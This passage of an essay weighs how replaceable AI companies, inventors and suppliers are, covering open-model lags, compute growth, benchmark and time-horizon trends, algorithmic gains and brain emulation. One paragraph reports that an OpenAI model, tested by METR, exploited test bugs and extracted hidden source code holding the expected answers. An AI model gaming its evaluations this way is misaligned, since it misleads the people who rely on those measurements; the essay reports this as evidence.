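All eight of the transformer's inventors had left Google by August 2023, but in November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro scored 153, ahead of the 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Google's case is harder to interpret because one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, had returned in 2024 to help lead the work on Gemini, as part of a deal that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion.

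The clearest loss was in safety research. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people, left in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. Leike complained that safety had come second to products. Other staff continued some of the work, but OpenAI had less commercial reason to replace that team than to replace the people who improve its models.

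Losing nearly all its staff at once would affect an AI company differently from losing a few people. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days and the mass departure never happened, so the episode didn't show what an AI company is worth without its staff.

### How far behind the rivals are

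How long others take to match a laboratory is a rough measure of how replaceable it is. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

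This is a lenient test. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag becomes six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about what OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures mostly give longer lags:

| Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months |
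| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Matching GPT-4, released in March 2023 | more than a year |

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models?*, the cyber-task figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the GPT-4 figure from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, but a model that scores well on them may still not be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although they think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the same jobs as closed ones.

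In one respect, all these lags overstate the delay that losing a single company would cause, because its nearest rivals also have closed models. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them. If any one of the four had shut down in February, users would have had a model about as good within weeks.

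In another respect the lags are too short, because the followers learn from the leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. Epoch AI guesses that this technique lets a company match a leader's general abilities with several times less compute. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, and one published experiment needed only about 4 billion to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. A developer who catches up in four months by copying the leader's answers would need longer without a leader to copy, but how much longer is unknown. The difference matters most if all the leading companies stop together, because the open developers would then lose both the answers and the proof that the next step is possible, and would still have only a fraction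 of the compute.

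## Measured growth in computing and AI

The growth curves of computing kept rising through wars, bankruptcies and the deaths of most of the field's pioneers. They are smooth enough that Kurzweil thought the effects of individual inventors averaged out. Whether he was right depends on what the curves measure and why they kept rising.

### Cheaper computing and bigger training runs

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, or 32-fold per decade, and the industry roughly matched that pace for the next forty years.

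Kurzweil's curve covers a longer period and tracks a different quantity, the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated the total improvement since calculation by hand at 1.7 trillion-fold or more. But he found that progress was much slower before a sharp break around the Second World War. His data therefore give the least support to the early part of Kurzweil's curve, which Kurzweil needs to show that the trend doesn't depend on the chip industry.

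The compute that goes into training AI models has grown much faster. For a language model, one can estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Companies now keep both numbers secret for their best models, so the recent part of this curve relies on indirect estimates.

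Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Over ten years that would be

4.1¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 million

and Moore's law would supply only a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 42,000 came from buying more chips, running them for longer and designing them specially for neural networks. Most of that is a matter of how much people were willing to spend.

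### Benchmark scores and time horizons

Compute is an input. For the output, there are two widely used series. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of the scores given earlier for GPT-5 and its rivals, combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model. The statistical model behind it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d)))

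where m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Because the models' sets of benchmarks overlap, this puts two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics alone, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable scores 167.

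METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task a model can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. METR pays professionals to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times on each task. It then runs each model on each task six times, fits an S-shaped curve like Epoch's with human time in place of benchmark difficulty, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

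In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. But the best models were already becoming too capable for the new set to measure precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set contained few tasks that long, and that METR had often guessed how long people would take on them. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

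In November, METR published a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

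Some of the apparent ability may come from cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when models must answer without writing out their reasoning, the horizon is only about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and has doubled about once a year since 2019. Models also lag on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

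Figures from ordinary work are lower too. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. So the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work in October was probably somewhere near three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's, some 30 to 40 times shorter than his extrapolation from METR's results. His comparison is rough, because he inferred the METR figures from index scores and adjusted OpenAI's figures himself. But METR had warned of a gap in this direction, since its tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were new to the code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested those two models, which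 now top the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

This gap is a reason to be cautious about premise 3, that the prerequisites suffice for human-level AI. It is a much weaker reason to be cautious about premise 1, because results on real work are also improving quickly.

The shape of these curves depends partly on the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. The two series illustrate his point. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would be

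14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings a year

or one about every four months. The same progress is a straight line on the index and an exponential in hours. Neither shape tells us whether AI is approaching human ability at a steady rate or an accelerating one.

### What a smooth curve shows about individuals

Suppose a year's progress is the sum of many independent contributions, each of which typically differs from the average by about as much as the average itself. With n contributors, the total varies by roughly 1/√n of its average, which is 10% for a hundred contributors and 1% for ten thousand. The curve of progress in such a field would be smooth, and losing one contributor in a hundred would reduce progress by about 1%.

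But a curve can be smooth for other reasons. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks hides sudden jumps on any one of them. A curve of record scores takes the best model from several companies, so a bad year at one company may not appear. And if progress starts to fall behind, people can spend more to catch up, so a steady curve can hide large changes in spending.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the companies were in effect employing. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing by about 35% a year, the steady growth known as Moore's law. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to that growth rate as in 1971.

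A simple model roughly estimates progress without the extra researchers. It assumes that growth is proportional to the number of researchers, and that each further percentage gain takes more of them as chips get denser, at a rate fitted to the data. In this model, if the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, 43 years of work would have produced about 20 years' worth of the actual progress, leaving the chips of 2014 at about the level of 1991.

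The chip industry is good evidence that no single person is necessary, since it employed thousands of researchers and none of them could have changed the total much. But it offers little evidence that progress is automatic, because the growth rate stayed steady only while companies and governments kept raising the budget, and they could have decided not to.

Faster growth in spending and other inputs may partly explain the speed of AI progress over the past year. METR thinks that AI's own help with research accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to this growth in inputs.

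Epoch's table also allows a more direct test, at least for companies. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models that set records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. If we delete all of OpenAI's models from the table, we can see how much later somebody else reached the same scores:

| OpenAI model | Score | First other model to score at least as high | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3½ months |
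| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3½ months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 1½ months |

Seven months probably overstates the wait, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after less than three months, and the uncertainty in the scores is larger than that difference. But OpenAI's rivals could follow its example, so the table may understate how long they would have taken without it. Still, the leading company seems to have been only a few months ahead of the others for most of this period.

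Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Losing one company would therefore matter less than losing the whole country.

### Two ideas and a great deal of compute

Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress was less smooth than it had looked. An earlier analysis of hundreds of language models had shown what seemed to be another smooth curve. It estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, an average of 2.83-fold a year, or a doubling every eight months. On their own, those figures might suggest that hundreds of researchers had each contributed a small improvement.

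In ablation experiments, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute it took to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the changes in one model gave only 7.9-fold, because several of them partly did the same job. For three changes they could not test properly (better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their weights for each token), they used estimates from other papers. These brought the total to about 76-fold, with a factor of 290 still to be explained.

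They found most of the rest by training models of different sizes. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The two designs differed only modestly in the smallest models, but the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

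A small difference in scaling can have a large effect. In a hypothetical case, one method's error is proportional to C^-0.05, where C is compute, and another's to C^-0.06. If the two start out equal, the first needs C^1.2 to match what the second does with C. The second method's advantage is therefore C^0.2, which grows by a factor of about 2.5 with every hundredfold increase in its compute.

Extended to the largest training runs of 2023, the measured difference gives the following reconstruction:

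| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Equivalent growth in compute, at 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 4.2 years |
| Rebalancing model size and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7-fold | 11 months |
| All the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 8 months |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 5.8 years |

Because gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total and the transformer alone makes up 72%. A factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained. It could come from better data or from many small innovations that the researchers did not examine. Or the gap may not exist, since other work suggests that the 22,000 is about ten times too high.

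The reconstruction extrapolates a long way, so a small error in the measured scaling would become a large one. None of the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had more than 30 million weights, and their measurements start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute at which they calculate the gains. When they varied the difference between the two designs by up to 25%, the two big changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain. However, researchers have spent years making transformers scale well and have done very little of the same work on LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage. To calculate the gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing, Gundlach and colleagues also assume that developers had followed the earlier, mistaken rule, and nobody knows how many did.

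These results could mean that progress depended on very few ideas, and therefore on the people who had them. If 72% of a decade's improvement came from one design, and eight people at one company produced it, they seem much less replaceable than a typical chip engineer. The smooth earlier curve would then be misleading, because it spread one large jump over many years.

But those ideas produced large gains only because compute grew. By the same extrapolation, the transformer's efficiency gain was about 77-fold in 2017. It rose to several hundred-fold because developers trained bigger models, not because anyone improved the basic idea. Gundlach and colleagues show how this affects the measurements with the example of a series of ever-larger transformers that use only some of their weights for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not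 at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

I think the second reading is closer to the truth, though the two are compatible.

The last column of the table suggests why. Even if nobody had improved on the LSTM, the models of 2023 would have been about four years of compute growth behind, roughly level with those of 2019. If somebody else had invented the transformer two years later, most of that loss would have disappeared once developers adopted it.

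Two facts suggest the loss would have been larger. LSTMs make poor use of modern chips, which a count of operations leaves out. Investors also paid for bigger training runs because the transformer kept working as it grew, so compute might have grown more slowly with a worse design.

If a method's advantage appears only at large scale, a researcher with a small budget may test it, see little benefit and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute would therefore slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. They add that developers with the most compute have gained the most from algorithmic progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than Moore's law alone would give.

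### Whether the curves will bend

Modis objects that exponential growth is usually the early part of an S-curve, and processor speeds have already followed that pattern. They rose until about 2004, when heat limited them to three or four billion cycles a second, and have risen little since. Chip makers responded by putting more processors side by side. Graphics chips already worked this way, and the design suited neural networks.

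AI may have had a similar change of method in 2024. Models that don't reason at length before answering have improved by about 6 points a year on Epoch's index, against 14 for the overall record. If reasoning models had arrived a year later, and the record had risen by 6 points that year instead of 14, it would have ended up 8 points lower, which is about seven months of progress at the faster rate. This probably overstates the loss, because companies put less effort into the older kind of model once they had reasoning models.

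METR says it has seen no sign of slowing in time horizons. It doesn't fit S-curves because, with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the measurements lead to wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, doubts that technology in general has accelerated. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. His comparison depends on which inventions one lists and how one weighs them, and several readers replied with long lists of their own. He accepts the measurements of computing, but his argument is a fair objection to inferring from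 cheaper computing that everything else is speeding up too.

Nordmann's best example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute this way, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated from these figures that the rate would reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann called this a fantasy, because sending the bits took so much concentration. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann was too pessimistic about the technology, although it did not reach the speed of speech by 2020 as the enthusiasts had predicted.

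### Power, text and a few companies

Budgets are the most obvious limit. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.1-fold a year and the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold, spending on those runs must grow about 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion now, the largest run five years later would cost about $200 billion. Very few organizations could pay for that, and none would without expecting an enormous return.

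In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2024) estimated that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production. Large data centres take years to build, and growth can pause while companies wait for them. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reprints an Epoch AI forecast that no data centre will be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which Epoch expects a return to the trend.

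Text is also finite. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, training text should grow with the square root of compute, or about twofold a year. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so a model that followed this trend would need the whole stock in about 2028. Developers can partly get around this limit by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. But that works best for mathematics and programming, which may be why models are still weak at tasks that need judgment.

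Memory may matter as much as processing, because AI chips often sit idle waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these chips use.

None of these limits seems likely to stop growth immediately. According to Globaia's summary of METR's report, METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the study. The limits are also mostly matters of cost, since a company can build a power station if it expects to earn enough from the electricity.

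Some of the suppliers are much harder to replace. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so AI would probably be delayed by a year or two without Nvidia. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips for both companies, and its nearest rivals, Samsung and Intel, would need years to build enough factories. All three manufacturers depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips.

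China provides a rough test of how replaceable ASML is. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to Chinese customers since 2019, and China has spent heavily on building its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had a prototype that had not yet made a working chip. So even a rich country with a strong motive and help from former ASML engineers needs well over six years. If ASML closed, its existing machines would keep printing chips for a long time, but the next improvement in hardware might come a decade late. Almost none of ASML's tens of thousands of employees could cause such a delay by leaving.

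## What brain and mind research adds

I. J. Good believed that building an ultraintelligent machine would take a better understanding of the human brain or thought, as well as better computers. That view was still common in 2002, when the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce commissioned *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report that urged joint work in nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The report predicted that understanding the mind and brain would "enable the creation of a new species of intelligent machine systems". It said that within fifty years such machines might create enough wealth to feed, house and educate everyone in the world.

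If they were right, premise 1 also needs steady progress in brain research. Engineers could use that research to borrow ideas about how brains perceive and learn, or to try to copy a whole brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, without first finding out how it thinks.

### Ideas that AI borrowed

Neural networks began as a theory of the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as simple switches that could carry out logic. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned by adjusting its own connections.

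Convolutional networks, the type that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, draw more specifically on research into the visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in cats and found some that responded to an edge at a particular angle in one spot, and others that responded to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, designed a network that alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of neuron. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes.

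A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole picture. Connecting every pixel of a 200 × 200 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 40,000 × 40,000 weights, or 1.6 billion, but a filter five pixels square has only 25 weights.

Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats probably brought convolutional networks forward by some years, but somebody would very likely have invented them anyway. An object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, so it makes sense to look for it everywhere with the same filter, and programmers were already using fixed filters to find edges in the 1960s. Reusing a filter also reduces the number of weights, and this sharing of weights isn't biological, because a brain has no obvious way to copy the strength of one connection to thousands of others.

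In the study of reward, ideas travelled in both directions. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn from surprise, meaning the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this into temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its expectations from moment to moment. In its simplest form, the error it learns from is

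δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and V is the total reward the program expects from then on. Suppose one unit of juice always follows a light. Once the program has learned this, the light, which comes without warning, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded much the same pattern in monkeys, from neurons that release the chemical dopamine. After training, the neurons fired at the light and not at the juice, and when the juice didn't come their firing dropped below its usual rate. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published an explanation of these recordings using temporal-difference learning, which AI researchers had based on an idea from psychology. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, started from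 a newer AI method that learns the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average, and found signs that dopamine neurons in mice do the same.

Psychologists also did much of the work on neural networks in the 1980s. Rumelhart was one, Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and their group wanted to explain human thought at least as much as to build useful machines. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences. He gave it no information about grammar, but its internal numbers came to separate nouns from verbs. Today's language models learn from the same task. But by then speech recognition engineers were also predicting the next word, for purely practical reasons, so AI researchers would have had the idea without Elman.

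### Whether AI still needs the brain

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argue that brain research can help AI in two ways. It can suggest new methods, and it can support existing ones, since a method that brains also use is probably worth pursuing. One of their examples is DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which stored its experiences and learned from them repeatedly, much as a rat's brain replays recent events while the animal rests. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced this technique in 1992 to make better use of scarce data, so it is a better example of brain research supporting an existing method than of it suggesting a new one.

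Anthony Zador and more than twenty colleagues, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, make a stronger claim in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They think neuroscience has driven progress in AI for decades and that further progress will depend on it. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They have a good point about bodies, because machines still move around unfamiliar places much less skilfully than most mammals. But roboticists may not need brain research to fix this, since more data and practice in simulation might be enough.

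In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision kept building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but each time, general methods that used more compute eventually did better. His argument counts against copying what brains know, but much less against copying how they learn. People sometimes read the essay as an argument against learning from the brain at all, which can't be quite right, since Sutton's own best-known method came partly from the study of animals.

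Recent language models mostly support him. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the efficiency gains came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, whose inventors did not rely on measurements of brains. Even "attention" took little from neuroscience besides its name. Bahdanau has said the idea came from remembering how his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts during translation exercises at school. The reconstruction leaves out the earliest contribution from brain research, because it starts with the LSTM, which was already a neural network.

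AI researchers had borrowed all the ideas described above by about 1990, and needed no further brain research to keep using them. If every neuroscience laboratory had closed in 2000, today's language models would probably exist in much the same form.

It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had studied neurons. Statisticians and control engineers had most of the mathematics. But neural networks gave disappointing results for decades, and researchers such as Hinton persisted largely because brains showed that something similar could work. Without that example, the approach might have had to wait until computers were fast enough for someone to discover it by chance.

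Brain research may yet supply new ideas for AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip can use several hundred. Carlos Ribeiro, a neuroscientist who worked on the latest map of the fly's nervous system, told Live Science in *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the nervous system's architecture could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems. This has not yet been demonstrated.

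### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Its appeal is that engineers would need to know how the parts of a brain work but not how they combine to produce thought. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the first detailed plan for it, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, in 2008. They divided the work into scanning a brain, turning the images into a model, and running the model. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues measured the field's progress since 2008 and put more weight on recording living brains than Sandberg and Bostrom had.

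Researchers therefore begin with a living animal. They usually modify its neurons genetically to glow when active, and film them under a microscope. Then they kill the animal, preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

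To run the map, programmers need an equation for each neuron. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model,

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

where V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Programmers adjust whatever they don't know until the model's activity matches the recordings, then test it on recordings they held back or connect it to a simulated body.

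A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it leaves out how strong each connection is, how long signals take, and the neurons' electrical properties. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, likens scanning a brain to reading the weights of an artificial network. By that comparison, an engineer who had all the weights but didn't know what each unit did with its inputs couldn't run the network.

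Zanichelli and colleagues also separate emulation from simulation. A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the person's style and opinions very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. They call this a simulation, because it matches the person's outputs without reproducing what caused them. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

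### What the copies can do so far

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. Forty years later, no one has faithfully emulated the worm. One of the best attempts, from 2024, models 136 of the neurons and makes a virtual worm crawl in a realistic zigzag.

Part of the difficulty is that the wiring alone doesn't determine where signals go. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the mapped connections.

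Work on flies has gone better than this would suggest. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a whole adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Software did most of the tracing, but people still spent 33 person-years correcting it. Philip Shiu and colleagues then used the map to build a crude simulation. Every neuron had the same properties, and the strength of each link was the number of connections, with a positive or negative sign, times one constant for the whole brain. They chose the constant so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would make a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

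The simulation got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Most of the predictions were about which neurons matter for feeding and grooming. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it is good evidence that a wiring map holds a lot of useful information. But the circuits for feeding and grooming are well studied, the simulated neurons are silent unless stimulated, and the model can't learn. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that describes the result.

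In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems said it had connected this sort of fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon's published brain model came from Shiu's paper, and that Eon had not released the new part, which links the model to the body. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, the brain scan had not included the neurons that drive the fly's muscles, so Eon attached the brain's signals to ready-made movements. The same article gives the 91% as the system's accuracy in reproducing behaviour, a much larger claim than the one Shiu tested.

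Newer maps do include those neurons. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) describes one from a team led by Harvard and Princeton laboratories, which *Nature* published in June. In September, *Cell* published another by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, with about 166,000 neurons. They had released it as a preprint in October 2025, before Eon's claim. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The two projects show that more than one team can map a fly's connectome, but they aren't an independent multiple discovery, because they were hardly secret from each other.

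People online soon posted demonstrations of the male fly playing video games. Mineault, who writes that "we have not uploaded flies", looked at the source code where he could find it and concluded that most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a music game, had trained on a single track and barely used visual input. In other demonstrations, a separate learning program did most of the playing.

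In mice, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS consortium published the map, which includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, in 2025. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in this tissue while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare structure and activity in the same animal.

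The model that best predicts such recordings doesn't use the wiring. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of activity from mice watching films, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new films. By the definitions in the 2025 report, this is a simulation. An earlier model from the Allen Institute in Seattle had 52,000 detailed neurons and was closer to an emulation. It matched how often real neurons fired in response to moving stripes, but a later study found that its electrical currents were wrong, and researchers had to change its connections to correct them. A model can evidently match the firing of real neurons while getting the causes wrong, which is one of the main worries about the approach.

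### From flies to people

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Best detailed map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | Crawling in a zigzag |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | Holding its place in moving water |
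| Fruit fly | 140,000 (166,000 with the nerve cord) | Complete | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | Responses in the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than 0.0001% of the brain | Average activity on brain scans |

Scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes). Correcting the map would be worse. Experts who checked the human sample needed more than 3.5 hours for each neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would need

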